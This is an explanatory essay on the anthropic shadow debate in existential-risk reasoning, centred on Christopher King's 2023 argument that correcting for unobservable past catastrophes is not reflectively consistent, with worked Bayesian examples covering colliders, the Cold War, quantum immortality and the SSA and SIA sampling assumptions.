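# "Anthropically Blind": Christopher King's argument against the anthropic shadow

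## The anthropic shadow and the first doubts about it, 2005–2022

The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could observe because they would have left no observers. The name also refers to reasoning that corrects for those catastrophes, since a long record of survival may be weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The idea belongs to the study of risks to the whole human species, such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions, where the record of the past is often researchers' main evidence. In June 2023 Christopher King argued on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decision-making, that anyone who corrects for the shadow would decide to stop doing so if they planned ahead. By then people had been arguing about the shadow for well over a decade.

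Most of the argument turns on Bayes's rule, which fixes how far a piece of evidence E should move someone's confidence in a hypothesis H:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, the confidence in H before seeing the evidence, and P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if H is true. Suppose someone puts the chance of rain overnight at 30% and finds the street wet in the morning. Rain wets the street nine times in ten, and on a dry night a cleaning lorry wets it one time in ten. Out of 100 nights, 27 have rain and a wet street and 7 have a wet street without rain, so confidence in rain should rise to 27/34, or about 79%. The rule is hard to dispute. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Fun With the Anthropic Principle*, proves it by multiplying both sides by P(E), which leaves the probability of E and H together on each side. Applying the rule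 becomes difficult when E includes the fact that somebody is alive to observe the evidence.

An observation selection effect is a bias that arises when a filter related to the observer determines what evidence can be seen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's online *Preprint archive* on the subject lists among the applications the question of why the next lane is faster. Part of the answer is that cars bunch up in slow lanes, so at any moment most drivers are in a slow lane, looking across at a faster one. They see the road correctly, but slow lanes are overrepresented among the positions they see it from.

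### The model of 2010

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), the astronomer Milan Ćirković, with Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, applied this thought to extinction. They began with a single possible catastrophe in some stretch of the past. It happens with probability P, and humanity then survives with probability Q. If it does not happen, humanity certainly exists today. The evidence is that we exist now.

There are two ways to get to the present. Either nothing happened, which has probability 1 − P, or the catastrophe happened and humanity came through, which has probability PQ. By Bayes's rule the probability that it happened, given that we exist, is

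PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The paper then defines an overconfidence factor η, which is P divided by that quantity:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

The worked example is an eruption on the scale of Toba, the Sumatran volcano that erupted 74,000 years ago and may have cut the human population to around 1,000. Suppose the probability of such an eruption is P = 0.5 and the probability that humanity survives it is Q = 0.1. The probability that the eruption happened, given that we exist, is then 0.05/0.55, or 1/11, and η is 0.55/0.1 = 5.5. Ćirković and colleagues took this to mean that the true probability is 5.5 times what we would infer from our past. Later critics disputed that interpretation because η does not compare P with anyone's considered estimate of P.

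The same formula can be written as η = P + (1 − P)/Q. With P held at 0.5, lowering Q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises η from 5.5 to 50.5, and lowering it to 0.001 raises η to 500.5. As long as P is below 1, η grows without limit as Q approaches 0. For a given Q, η is also larger for rarer events. At Q = 0.1, it is 9.91 when P = 0.01, compared with 5.5 when P = 0.5.

For example, if a thousand Earth-like planets all have P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, the catastrophe strikes 500 of them and leaves observers on 50. Observers then exist on 550 planets, and on 500 of those they find no trace of the catastrophe. If the observers on each planet estimate P from their own geological record, their estimates average one in eleven, when the true value is one in two. Better dating methods would not help, because the sample excludes the 450 planets where no observers survived. If Q is 0, every surviving geologist finds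 an empty record, whether P was one in a million or nine in ten.

The paper calls this region of unobservable history the anthropic shadow. Its general conclusion, the frequency correction, is that the observed rate of potentially lethal catastrophes underestimates the true rate. For example, nobody could ever find traces of a 100 km impactor having hit Earth in the last million years, so the absence of traces cannot show that such impacts hardly ever happen. The paper then models a series of catastrophes. The correction matters for risks whose frequency is estimated mostly from Earth's own record. It does not apply to a collision with a passing black hole, which would certainly be fatal, because astronomers can estimate that risk from the stars around us, and that evidence does not depend on Earth's having survived.

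Its sharpest use was against a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe. The space we live in may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If something knocked it into a lower one, the change would spread outwards, release enormous energy and alter the particles that make up all known matter. In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether a collider could set this off. Hut recounts in *Vacuum Stability* that laboratory collisions at the time of writing barely exceeded 1 TeV (a unit of energy used in particle physics), while pairs of cosmic rays had collided many times at energies up to 100 million TeV in our past light cone, the region from which a signal could have reached us. Space had stayed in its current state through these far more violent collisions, so there was no need to worry about colliders.

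In their 2010 paper, Ćirković and colleagues argue that this should not reassure us. A vacuum transition has Q = 0: if cosmic rays had set one off in our past, nobody would be here to notice, so we cannot infer from our existence how often they do. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) had already noted that our survival seems compatible even with vacuum decay sterilising a typical cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years. Considering the whole past light cone instead of just the Earth and Moon does not help, since a transition that started anywhere in it could have reached us. Ćirković and colleagues accept Hut and Rees's point that colliders add very few dangerous collisions to those that occur naturally. If the natural risk were 10⁻⁵⁰ per year, even a tenfold increase would be trivial. They object that our survival cannot establish the 10⁻⁵⁰ figure, and they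 find the same mistake in the 2008 safety study for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

### The collider that kept failing

The LHC had already prompted a stranger argument. After a mechanical failure in September 2008 damaged the machine and delayed it by about two months, people online began to say that the failure was no surprise, because a working LHC would have destroyed the world and left nobody to discuss it. In *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) thought the remark premature, since the collider would not yet have been producing collisions anyway, but he took the underlying question seriously. He asked how many times the LHC would have to fail, whether 10, 20 or 50, before you started to suspect that a working LHC is deadly. He compared this to asking how many times a coin must come up heads before you believe that someone has fixed it, which depends on how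 unlikely you thought a fixed coin was to begin with. He also asked whether, after 100 failures, you would keep the machine switched on and fire it only in the event of nuclear terrorism or a global economic crash, so that only people spared the disaster would remain.

Suppose the odds against a collider being deadly are a billion to one, and that colliders fail one time in five for ordinary reasons. If the collider is harmless, the probability of a failure is 1/5. If it is deadly, anyone still alive must see a failure, so the probability seems to be 1. Each failure would then multiply the odds of danger by five, and after thirteen failures the collider would be more likely deadly than not.

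The flaw shows up if we start from even odds and write out all the cases. A deadly collider that fails has probability 10%, and so does a harmless collider that fails. A deadly one that works has 40%, with nobody left, and a harmless one that works has the remaining 40%. Seeing a failure leaves the two 10% cases, and the odds are still even. The thirteen-failure calculation gets its five to one by taking the 40% in which everyone is dead and adding it to the case in which the deadly machine happened to break. (If the physics that made a collider deadly also made it likelier to break down, failures would be evidence of danger, but that would be ordinary evidence with nothing anthropic about it.)

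We can call this the failure inference, the claim that repeated lucky failures of a device are evidence that it would have killed everyone had it worked. It often shares a name with the no-update claim, which is that surviving a danger gives the survivor no evidence about how great the danger was. The LessWrong post *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* gives examples of both as the anthropic shadow argument. Its example of the no-update claim is that nuclear war might have wiped out humanity in the 1960s in 99% of possible worlds, and you would still have been born in one of the others.

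These claims differ from each other and from the frequency correction. The no-update claim is that we should ignore our survival, the failure inference is that we should worry more after a run of breakdowns, and the frequency correction is that we should raise an estimate taken from geological or historical records. But the first two are connected. Someone who accepts the no-update claim treats survival as certain whether or not the collider is deadly, so they should expect breakdowns if it is deadly but not if it is harmless. The failure inference therefore follows from the no-update claim once breakdowns are observed. Over the next decade, critics mostly challenged the step that both claims share, which is treating survival as certain.

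### Guns, coins and the Cold War

Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *No Anthropic Evidence*, turned the collider question into a game. Someone tosses a coin, hides the result, and loads a gun only if the coin landed tails. In each round, you either toss your own coin or quit. If your coin lands heads, nothing happens. If it lands tails, the trigger is pulled, and you die if the gun is loaded or go free if it is empty. Quitting carries a 75% chance of death whether or not the gun is loaded. Nesov asks whether you should quit after tossing 1,000 heads in a row.

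Seeing 1,000 heads leaves the chance that the gun is loaded at 50%. After one round there are four equally likely combinations of the hidden coin and your own. Seeing heads on yours rules out two of them, one with a loaded gun and one with an empty gun, so the odds are still 50–50, and each further head leaves them there. You should therefore keep playing, since a 50% chance of death is better than 75%. The argument for stopping assumes that you could only have lived to see so many heads if tails would have killed you, which would mean that the gun is loaded and playing on is almost certain death. Nesov's general lesson was that the possibility of dying affects your evidence only if it changes the probability of what you did observe, as it would if a loaded gun somehow biased the coin. Several commenters replied that 1,000 heads should make you suspect a biased coin, which is true, but a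 biased coin is not by itself evidence about whether the gun is loaded.

Some replies brought in quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Suppose your tosses are quantum events, and the hidden coin stands for a law of physics, so that the gun is loaded in all branches or in none. If every copy of you plays to the end, there is a 50% chance that essentially nobody survives and a 50% chance that nobody dies. Planning to quit after 1,000 heads changes the outcome only in the 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ branches that reach 1,000 heads. If the gun is loaded, quitting saves you in a quarter of those branches, but if it is empty, quitting kills you in three quarters of them.

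An agent that values every branch equally will play on. But one commenter pointed out that an agent might care more about saving a few copies of itself when hardly any others are left. Another made this precise with an agent for whom losing half of its remaining branches is equally bad however many remain, and found that it should quit even though it still thinks the gun has a 50% chance of being loaded. So the urge to quit may reflect a preference about how survival is spread across branches, in which case it doesn't show that the 1,000 heads were evidence.

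One commenter defended the inference. After two quantum tosses, a loaded gun leaves one living copy of you, who saw two heads. An empty gun leaves four by this count, and only one of them saw two heads. If you are equally likely to be any living copy within each case, seeing two heads makes it 80% likely that the gun is loaded. The calculation is consistent, but it gives the lone survivor all the weight that four copies share when the gun is empty. The same step made thirteen collider failures look so alarming.

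The 2014 LessWrong post *Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* began with a Facebook thread in which someone asked why nuclear war never came. The most popular answer was that you are more likely to live in a world without one. The post compares this with asking why King George VI had five siblings. You know that he had five, so a person with exactly your knowledge could not exist in a world where he had six, and by that standard your existence "explains" the number of his siblings too. Commenters objected that a nuclear war changes how many people are around to ask questions, while an extra prince does not, which weakens the parallel. The objection doesn't undermine the post's more practical point, which is that people who ask why there was no war want to know whether we were lucky or the forecast was wrong, and the popular answer doesn't help them find out.

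In *Anthropics made easy?*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) attacked the no-update claim directly, arguing that our survival of the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. By his account, five of the seven people he asked about this, at or around a conference on effective altruism, got it wrong, and he had missed it himself until a few months before. People are misled because, if we are having this conversation, humanity survived, however dangerous the Cold War was. That is true, but it gives the probability of survival given the conversation, while the question is about the probability that the Cold War was safe given survival. Survival is more likely in a safe Cold War than in a dangerous one, so by Bayes's rule it should raise our confidence that the Cold War was safe, though not necessarily by much.

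A commenter objected that the probability of observing our own survival is 1, because dead people observe nothing, and that evidence with probability 1 cannot move anyone. Armstrong answered that the alternative to "we observe that we survived" is "we do not observe it", which includes our not being there at all. He added a case in which nuclear war turns everyone into mutants instead of killing them. Unmutated people could never observe that war either, so the commenter's rule would make its absence certain too, and almost any observation could be made uninformative in the same way. Another commenter diagnosed the disagreement as a matter of timing. Someone who already knows that they survived has nothing left to learn from being told so, but their estimate of the danger ought to include that knowledge already. I think this is right about the arithmetic, though

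 it leaves open what people born after the Cold War should conclude. Armstrong later marked the rest of the post, a general theory of anthropic probability, as obsolete, but the Cold War argument comes before that notice.

Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) argues mainly against the frequency correction, but it also gives the no-update claim a difficult test. Suppose one gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at yourself, pull the trigger and live. Bayes's rule implies that you should now be 99.9% sure you picked the safer gun, whereas the no-update claim implies that you have learned nothing, since you could not have observed the other outcome.

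Jonas Moss, commenting on a draft, took the second view and did not find it strange. Moss said that intuitions about probability are often wrong, and least trustworthy in problems like this one. Crisford then stopped appealing to intuition and added a second round. If you learned nothing from the first round, you should not mind whether you keep your gun or swap it for the other, so a trivial bribe would be enough to make you swap. But an outsider betting before the first shot on who will survive both rounds would give a player who keeps the same gun about a 50% chance, because that player survives if the first pick was the safe gun and almost never otherwise. A player who swaps has about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because they have to face the dangerous gun in one of the two rounds.

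Moss gave up the objection, having come to think it incoherent to treat survival as certain when learning about the guns but uncertain when deciding what to do next. Moss remained uneasy, though, about pretending that we could have observed our own non-existence. Crisford concluded from the case only that another way of assigning probabilities is better than the no-update way if the probabilities are meant to guide decisions, not that the no-update way is wrong. Someone could therefore keep the no-update claim as a view about belief and refuse to act on it. King's argument a year later was directed at people who do act on it.

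## King's argument of June 2023 and the objections to it

King argues against a narrower idea than the term "anthropic shadow" suggests. He means the kind of inference made in Yudkowsky's post about the failing collider, that we must change how we update on evidence because we are blind to situations in which we don't exist. This includes the failure inference and the no-update claim but not the frequency correction, and his post does not discuss the 2010 formula. King also accepts the truism, sometimes called by the same name, that nobody has experience of situations in which they died.

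King objects that correcting for the anthropic shadow is not reflectively consistent. A way of reasoning is reflectively consistent if an agent who uses it and plans ahead would choose to keep using it. King argues that people who correct for the shadow could use their current reasoning to justify abandoning the correction. Nesov's game with the hidden coin had already shown that the correction leads to bad decisions in one case, but King wanted an argument that covered all of them.

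### Anthropic undeath

King starts with an agent that has not yet faced the danger. To maximize its expected payoff, it chooses a policy, a plan fixed in advance for what to do in each situation that may arise. King then supposes that wherever the agent would have died, it goes on existing but can only do nothing from then on. He calls this anthropic undeath. The outcome keeps the value it had before the change, including everything the agent loses by dying.

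An agent that can only do nothing has the same effect on the world as a dead one, so each policy has the same value in the altered story as in the real one. The best policy is therefore the same in both. The agent in the altered story never stops existing, so it has no unobservable outcomes to correct for, and its best policy uses ordinary updating. The best policy in the real story must therefore use it too.

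King said that the argument could be made mathematical but that he hadn't got around to it. In the simplest case the missing step is short. Let e be a situation the agent might find itself in, including the fact that it is alive. When it plans what to do in e, the contribution of an action a to its expected payoff is the sum, over all hypotheses H, of

P(H) × P(e | H) × U(a, H)

where U is the payoff of the action if H is true. Dividing the whole sum by P(e) doesn't change which action is best, and it turns the first two factors into P(H | e), the probability that Bayes's rule gives. Because the agent is planning ahead, P(e | H) includes the chance of surviving to reach e. Situations in which the agent is dead add terms of their own, but it has no choice to make there. The derivation assumes that the agent weighs outcomes by their probability as seen in advance, and that its plan for one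 situation doesn't affect the payoffs in another.

One reader objected that a ghost might still feel things. Someone who expects heaven or hell after death will act differently from someone who expects nothing, so undeath would change the payoffs. King replied that undeath begins, by definition, when experience ends, so if there is an afterlife, undeath begins after it. He added that an agent, in the abstract, is just a tree of decisions, and "death" is a name for the point where the tree stops. A program trained by trial and error "dies" in this sense at the end of each training episode, although its code still exists. If we can move the point of death without changing any payoff, a sound principle of reasoning shouldn't depend on where that point is.

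### The deadly coin

King uses the example of a coin with sides marked zero and one. You initially think the coin is equally likely to be fair or to always land zero. Before each flip, you state a probability p that it will land one, and your friend Timmy then receives 1000(1 − (p − x)²) cookies, where x is the result. Timmy gets the most cookies on average if you state the probability you actually believe. If the coin lands one, you die and the game ends, but Timmy keeps his cookies.

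Suppose you have seen seven zeros. If your survival tells you nothing, the coin is still as likely to be fair as not, and you should state 1/4. Now consider the same moment from before the game. The chance that the coin always lands zero is 1/2. The chance that it is fair and lands zero seven times running is 1/2 × 1/128, or 1/256. In all other cases you are already dead and have no eighth forecast to make. The expected payoff of planning to state p is therefore

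1000 × [½(1 − p²) + (1/256)(1 − ½p² − ½(1 − p)²)]

This is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when p = (1 − 2p)/256, or p = 1/258. After n zeros, 2ⁿ⁺¹ takes the place of 256, and the best forecast is

p = 1 / (2(2ⁿ + 1))

Bayes's rule gives the same number. At n = 0 it is 1/4, so the two ways of reasoning agree before the first flip and differ once you survive one. By the eighth flip, the forecast of 1/4 is more than 64 times too high. Its expected payoff on that flip is 471.4 cookies, about 30 fewer than the 502.0 expected from forecasting 1/258.

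The example assumes that Timmy's cookies still matter after you die. If you care only about payoffs you live to see, you should ignore every case in which the coin lands one, so your best forecast is 0. The forecast then no longer shows what you believe, since you lose nothing by being wrong about your own death. But this doesn't support the anthropic shadow, because stating 1/4 now loses you about 31 cookies, while stating 1/258 loses you less than a hundredth of one.

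The coin example tests the no-update claim. King says that collider failures, nuclear close calls and strange anti-correlations work in basically the same way. The anti-correlations come from an earlier suggestion that if two kinds of disaster never coincide, that may be because the combination would have killed us. Suppose pandemics and recessions each strike in half of all years, independently. The chance that they never coincide in ten years is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 5.6%. If the combination is deadly, the chance that we are alive after ten years and have never seen it is also 5.6%. Ten years in which the two never coincide are equally surprising whether or not the combination is deadly, so we can't use that record to tell whether it is.

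### Protectors and lucky hats

A defender of the shadow might ask what King would think after a million collider accidents. If that many would convince him, then a few should convince him a little. King answers that the accidents would instead be evidence for an "anthropic angel", his term for the hypothesis that some mechanism keeps protecting the observer from death. His examples include a real Superman who sabotages the collider, a universe that gets resampled whenever you die, and even car engineers, because they designed the car to protect you more than the rest of the car.

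The thirteen-failure calculation went wrong for a deadly collider, but it is sound for a protector that always breaks the collider, because a protector really would make failure certain. If the odds against a protector start at a billion to one, and colliders otherwise fail one time in five, a protector is more likely than not after thirteen failures.

King's practical conclusion is nearly the opposite of the anthropic shadow's. A protector that has broken the collider thirteen times will probably break it again, and King says he wouldn't protest to stop such a machine. If the protector acts only against deadly machines, the failures also make it more likely that this one is deadly, but only by making it more likely that the machine is deadly and something will keep it from working.

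King allows that someone who doubts the protector's reliability might still be cautious. If you start out thinking every level of reliability equally likely and then learn of thirteen rescues, the chance of a fourteenth rescue is 14/15. As King says, you now trust the protector more than you did at the start, but a 1-in-15 chance of destroying the world is still an excellent reason to leave the machine off.

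King's other example involves no death. A forgetful person has a lucky fedora, and odd coincidences keep preventing its loss. The version of that person who is wearing the fedora can't observe its loss, yet nobody would conclude that the hat had been in great danger all along. After enough coincidences, the sensible conclusion would be that something is protecting the hat.

One commenter agreed about ordinary updating but preferred to rule out protectors from the start. King thought it unnatural to give protectors a probability of exactly zero, which no evidence could raise. He also pointed out that the deadly coin doesn't involve a protector anyway.

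King also said he would count it in the anthropic shadow's favour if people who applied it to personal risks, such as car crashes, consistently made better decisions than people who didn't, provided there was no simpler explanation, such as one bias cancelling another. He expected the people who applied it to do worse. This test is fair because whoever compares the two groups can count the drivers who died. King said no run of accidents or close calls would change his mind.

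### Near misses

In the first substantial objection, a commenter replaced the single coin with several. Each coin is equally likely to be fair or to land zero every time, and you die only if all of them land one on the same flip. If there are two coins and you eventually see each land one while the other lands zero, both must be fair. The chance of dying on the next flip is then 1 in 4, however long you have survived. That looks like a shadow, because the absence of past deaths hides a serious danger.

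King agreed with the calculation but not with the name. Suppose that when all the coins land one, you find a diamond in a box instead of dying. You could flip many times without finding a diamond and still have to conclude that your chance of finding one next time is 1 in 4. The evidence is how you saw each coin land, and it is equally strong whether the outcome is a diamond or death.

The commenter then proposed that suspiciously well-timed accidents at the collider would indicate an anthropic shadow, for example if birds became more likely to drop baguettes on the machinery as the energy went up. King asked why this would be evidence that the collider destroys the world rather than that it doesn't. Such accidents are evidence of neither unless birds drop more baguettes on deadly colliders than on harmless ones.

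The commenter ended by largely agreeing with him, and suggested a better model in which one of the coins is hidden. On this view you learn about the visible coins and nothing about the hidden one, which isn't quite right. With one visible coin and one hidden one, whenever the visible coin lands one and you live, the hidden coin must have landed zero. After ten such escapes, the odds are 1,024 to 1 that the hidden coin always lands zero. The only flips where you learn nothing about the hidden coin by surviving are those where the visible coin lands zero, since that is enough to save you.

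### Information that arrives too late

Another commenter accepted that survivors might update but doubted that the update could ever be useful. The commenter gave the example of two rounds of Russian roulette with one bullet and an unknown number of chambers. You win a prize for surviving both rounds, or a smaller one for stopping after the first. Anyone who could use information from the first round must have survived it, so survival seems to offer no guidance. King replied that surviving at least shows you that the gun has more than one chamber, and the commenter conceded only that.

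An example shows that survival can offer more. Suppose the gun holds one bullet and is equally likely to have two chambers or six, and you spin the cylinder before each shot. Surviving both rounds pays 100, stopping after surviving one pays 69, and dying pays nothing. Your chance of surviving both rounds is 1/4 with two chambers and 25/36 with six, so before the first shot, planning to continue has an expected value of 47.2. Your average chance of surviving the first round is 2/3, so planning to stop after it has an expected value of 46.0.

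After surviving the first round, someone who updates gives a 62.5% probability that the gun has six chambers. For them, the second round offers a 70.8% chance of 100, which is better than stopping with 69. Someone who refuses to update still puts that chance at 66.7% and stops, abandoning the plan that was best at the start. The objection is partly correct, because surviving gives you no reason to depart from a plan that already allowed for it.

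A later LessWrong post developed this objection into a general theory of "deadly games". Contrary to King, the author argued that the shadow is real, trivial and unrelated to death. In the main example, you fire a six-chambered revolver at an antique vase. Somewhere between one and five chambers are loaded, and you spin the cylinder before each shot. Each time the chamber is empty, you earn a reward R. A bullet destroys the vase and ends the game, but until then you may quit and take the vase, which is worth V.

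If n chambers are loaded, playing for as long as possible earns R(6 − n)/n on average, so it beats quitting only when n is small enough. The author argued that you can never find out whether n is that small. If you are still playing, you have seen only empty chambers, so the probability of seeing them, given that you are still playing, is 1 for every n.

Several readers objected that surviving so far is itself evidence that the game is safer. Suppose a six-chamber gun is equally likely to have one loaded chamber or five. Surviving one shot is five times as likely with one loaded chamber, so the probability that only one is loaded rises from 1/2 to 5/6. King answered that such an update never saves anyone, because it only ever makes the game look safer, so players carry on whether or not they were right to start.

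That is true of this game, but one reader pointed out that people don't always choose to start. If the vase is worth 4R, the best choice can depend on whether you have already been made to play. Playing on earns 5R on average with one loaded chamber and 0.2R with five, so at even odds it is worth 2.6R, and taking the vase is better. But if someone first makes you fire once and the chamber is empty, playing on is worth 4.2R, and refusing the vase is better. The reader thought this kind of forced play resembles our position with catastrophic risks. King replied, "True enough, I guess," but still wondered how to reconcile the two views.

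The disagreement is clearer in the post's second game. Three chambers are always loaded, but an unknown fraction b of the bullets are blanks, which go off harmlessly. The author treated survival as certain when estimating b, and concluded that many empty chambers and few blanks are a bad sign. On that reasoning, which is the failure inference with empty chambers in place of collider breakdowns, a player who began with every value of b equally likely would lower their estimate from 50% to about 12% after ten empty chambers and no blanks. But half the chambers are empty whatever b is, so drawing an empty one is no evidence about b, and the estimate should stay at 50%.

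The author noted in the method's favour that survivors' estimates tend to converge on the true value of b. This is true, but some games leave far more survivors than others. Suppose you have fired 30 times and seen 20 empty chambers and 10 blanks, which is the typical record of a survivor when b is one half. If every bullet were blank, you would expect 15 blanks, and the chance of exactly 10 would be only 2.8%. But if half the bullets were real, the chance of surviving 30 shots with that record would be 1,024 times smaller, because hardly anyone lasts that long. A player who starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should therefore think it far more likely that all the bullets are blank.

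The post's remaining point is a practical warning that players who start a bad game often lose before they can learn that it is bad. The author concluded that they need information from outside the game, such as knowledge of how the gun works. This is compatible with King's argument, which is about how to use the evidence you have and doesn't guarantee that you will get enough of it in time.

### Quantum immortality

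Other defenders of the anthropic shadow appeal to the many-worlds interpretation. If at least one branch of reality always contains a living copy of you, perhaps you should expect to find yourself there, however dangerous your life is. This idea, called quantum immortality, would mean that you could be certain in advance of surviving.

Miller and Turchin show what follows with a thought experiment. You guess the tenth digit of π without knowing it and go to sleep. Seven quantum coins are then tossed, and you die in your sleep unless your guess was right or all seven land heads. Your guess has a 10% chance of being right, and if it is wrong, you have a 1 in 128 chance of waking anyway. On waking, you should be 93.4% sure that you guessed correctly. But if you were certain the night before that you would wake, it seems you could have been 93.4% sure of the digit then, just by making this arrangement.

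Without quantum immortality there is no puzzle. Your chance of waking was 10.7%, and waking is informative because you might well not have woken. A commenter on *Quantum Immortality* added that if many people went through the experiment, others would find about 93.4% of the survivors' guesses correct. The paradox comes from treating survival as certain at night but as evidence in the morning. Moss had come to think the same combination incoherent in Crisford's case of the two guns.

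Miller and Turchin also take seriously a possibility they call the future anthropic shadow. If you are going to survive anyway, you may already be able to see the conditions that will save you, such as progress in extending life. They distinguish this from Bostrom's original term, which concerns underestimating past risks.

King treats quantum immortality as one more anthropic angel. He considers it a complicated extra empirical hypothesis that doesn't follow from many worlds and deserves a very low prior. He compares it with "quantum fedoralessness", the idea that you only ever experience branches in which nobody gives you a fedora. If you have never owned a fedora, your whole life is consistent with this idea, but you still have no reason to believe it.

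A defender replied that the comparison is unfair because many worlds guarantees a surviving copy and implies nothing about hats. The defender also argued that a long enough run of luck would distinguish the two ideas, and claimed that thirty rounds of roulette at even odds would be too many for any of the Earth's 8 billion people to survive. On average about seven would survive, though the chance of even one survivor falls below 1% after forty rounds, so the argument works with forty. But the existence of a surviving branch doesn't determine how strongly you should expect to be in it. If you weight branches in the usual way, surviving forty rounds is just as improbable with many worlds as with one, so it is no evidence for either.

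The usual weighting is the Born rule, which makes the probability of an outcome proportional to the square of its amplitude, a number quantum mechanics assigns to it. King says you should care about branches in the same proportion. His planning argument then applies unchanged, because the branches in which you die keep their full weight. He concedes that without this rule "some sort of Quantum Anthropic Shadow could be true", though he expects it would have strange consequences.

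A commenter on *Quantum Immortality* argued that an agent that counts only the branches it survives should accept any bet that pays a trivial sum on heads and kills it in its sleep on tails. It would keep accepting such bets until it had died in almost every branch, and everyone it knew would have watched it die. The reply granted that this makes quantum immortality a bad policy to recommend, and maintained only that the idea makes sense from the first-person perspective.

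## Catastrophes before our birth: the Cold War case

King's proof requires an agent who exists before the danger and can plan for it. Nobody born after 1991 could have planned for the Cold War, and nobody planned for prehistoric eruptions. Yet King concludes that we can treat our survival of dangers including the Cold War as ordinary evidence. In the comments, he conceded that he technically couldn't reflect on the Cold War in advance because it came before he was born, and he said that anthropic problems that begin before you exist still puzzled him.

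His stopgap was that it would be highly unnatural to suppose that things changed when he was born, and would go against the Copernican principle, the rule that we shouldn't assume our own place or time is special. This lets you apply an estimate of the danger to years before your birth, but it doesn't establish whether those years count as evidence. Suppose the yearly chance of a war that kills everyone has always been either 1% or 5%, and that there have been thirty years without one since you were born and forty-five before that. Your own thirty years multiply the odds in favour of the lower figure by about 3.4, while all seventy-five multiply them by about 22. By King's argument, someone old enough to have planned for the whole period should use 22, but the stopgap alone doesn't justify your using it.

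A fantasy story that King retells in his post shows the same gap. A council keeps summoning heroes from other worlds to fight a force called the Dust, and the council's own world has survived more than a thousand of these fights by absurd luck. One reader pointed out that if many worlds are fighting the Dust and each summons heroes at random, a hero can only arrive in a world that has survived so far. The hero would then find a long record of survival even if every fight was very dangerous, whereas the council lived through the fights and should learn from them. King agreed that the hero and the council should technically start from different priors. He added that worlds where survival takes less luck leave more survivors, so the hero should still doubt that it was all luck. That reply no longer relies on planning ahead, because it treats the hero as randomly drawn from the heroes of all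 surviving worlds.

King says in a footnote that his argument works under the two best-known rules for drawing observers, provided the universe is infinite. It can fail under stranger rules, such as drawing only from observers in the observable universe and excluding Boltzmann brains (minds formed by random fluctuations). King calls this rule weird but sees no reflective inconsistency in it.

### Two ways to draw yourself at random

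Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which Bostrom set out in *Anthropic Bias* (2002), you reason as if a possible world were chosen according to its prior probability and you were then chosen at random from its observers. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you also weight each world by the number of observers it contains.

Suppose a fair coin determines who exists. Heads creates one person in a red jacket, and tails creates ten people, one in red and nine in blue. You wake in the dark. The chance of heads is 1/2 under SSA but 1/11 under SIA, because tails creates ten times as many people. Then the lights come on and you see that your jacket is red, which was certain on heads but had only a 1 in 10 chance on tails. The chance of heads rises to 10/11 under SSA. Under SIA it rises to 1/2, because the new evidence exactly cancels the earlier weighting toward tails.

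The doomsday argument is the same calculation with more people. Suppose humanity will number either a billion or a trillion in total, with equal probability, and you learn that you are human number 45,639,104. Under SSA, you are a thousand times more likely to be that particular human if the total is a billion, so the odds are 1,000 to 1 that humanity ends early. Under SIA, you start with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the larger total and end at even odds, which avoids the doomsday argument. The drawback is that if two theories of the universe are equally well supported and one implies a trillion times as many observers, SIA makes that one a trillion times more likely without any further experiment.

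King first thought his argument refuted the doomsday argument, but later weakened that claim. The chance that someone with exactly his experiences is among the first 60 billion humans is the same whether 120 billion people or 10¹⁰⁰ will ever live, so being early is no evidence for either total. He admitted that this doesn't make the doomsday argument reflectively inconsistent, because he couldn't have planned before the universe began. He also worried that a "pre-existence" version of himself might not share his priors.

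### Taylor's model

On 27 July 2023, Jessica Taylor applied both assumptions to the Cold War in the post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (alternatively titled *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*). Taylor had expected SSA to support the no-update claim if only one world was inhabited, but found that this was wrong.

The model has a single world. Its underlying nuclear risk is either high or low, and it either has a cold war or doesn't. The four combinations are equally likely. A cold war ends humanity 99% of the time if the risk is high and 10% of the time if it is low. A billion people live before the time of the cold war, and another billion live after it unless humanity has ended.

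If there are 400 equally likely histories, 100 of each kind, then 200 are high-risk. Before you know anything about when you live, SSA counts histories, so the probability of high risk is 200/400, or 50%. SIA counts people instead. The high-risk histories contain 301 billion people and the low-risk ones 390 billion, because high-risk histories more often end early, so the probability of high risk under SIA is 301/691, or 43.6%.

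Now you learn that there was a cold war and that you live after it. Only one of the high-risk histories with a cold war has people living after it, compared with 90 of the low-risk ones. Under both SIA and SSA, the odds are 90 to 1 in favour of low risk, so the probability of high risk is about 1.1%. The two agree because every remaining history contains two billion people. SIA's weighting multiplies both sides of the odds by the same number, and under SSA your chance of being in the later billion is one half in every remaining history. Other values for the risks would change the odds, but SIA and SSA would still agree.

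A later example can be checked by hand. It comes from a commenter named Trammell, who replied when Rose (2024) shared *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024), a paper that argues against the frequency correction, on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the example, a world lasts at most two years, and one observer lives in each year. The risk that a supervolcano ends the world after the first year is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10. You find yourself in year two.

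Under SSA, the probability of being in year two is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 if the risk is high and 9/10 × 1/2 = 9/20 if it is low. The average is 7/20 (the comment misprints it as 4/5), so the probability of high risk is

(1/2 × 1/4) / (7/20) = 5/14

SIA also gives a 5/14 probability that the risk is high, because the expected number of year-two observers is 1/2 if the risk is high and 9/10 if it is low. You would get the same result from a first year without rain if the chance of rain had been either 1/2 or 1/10.

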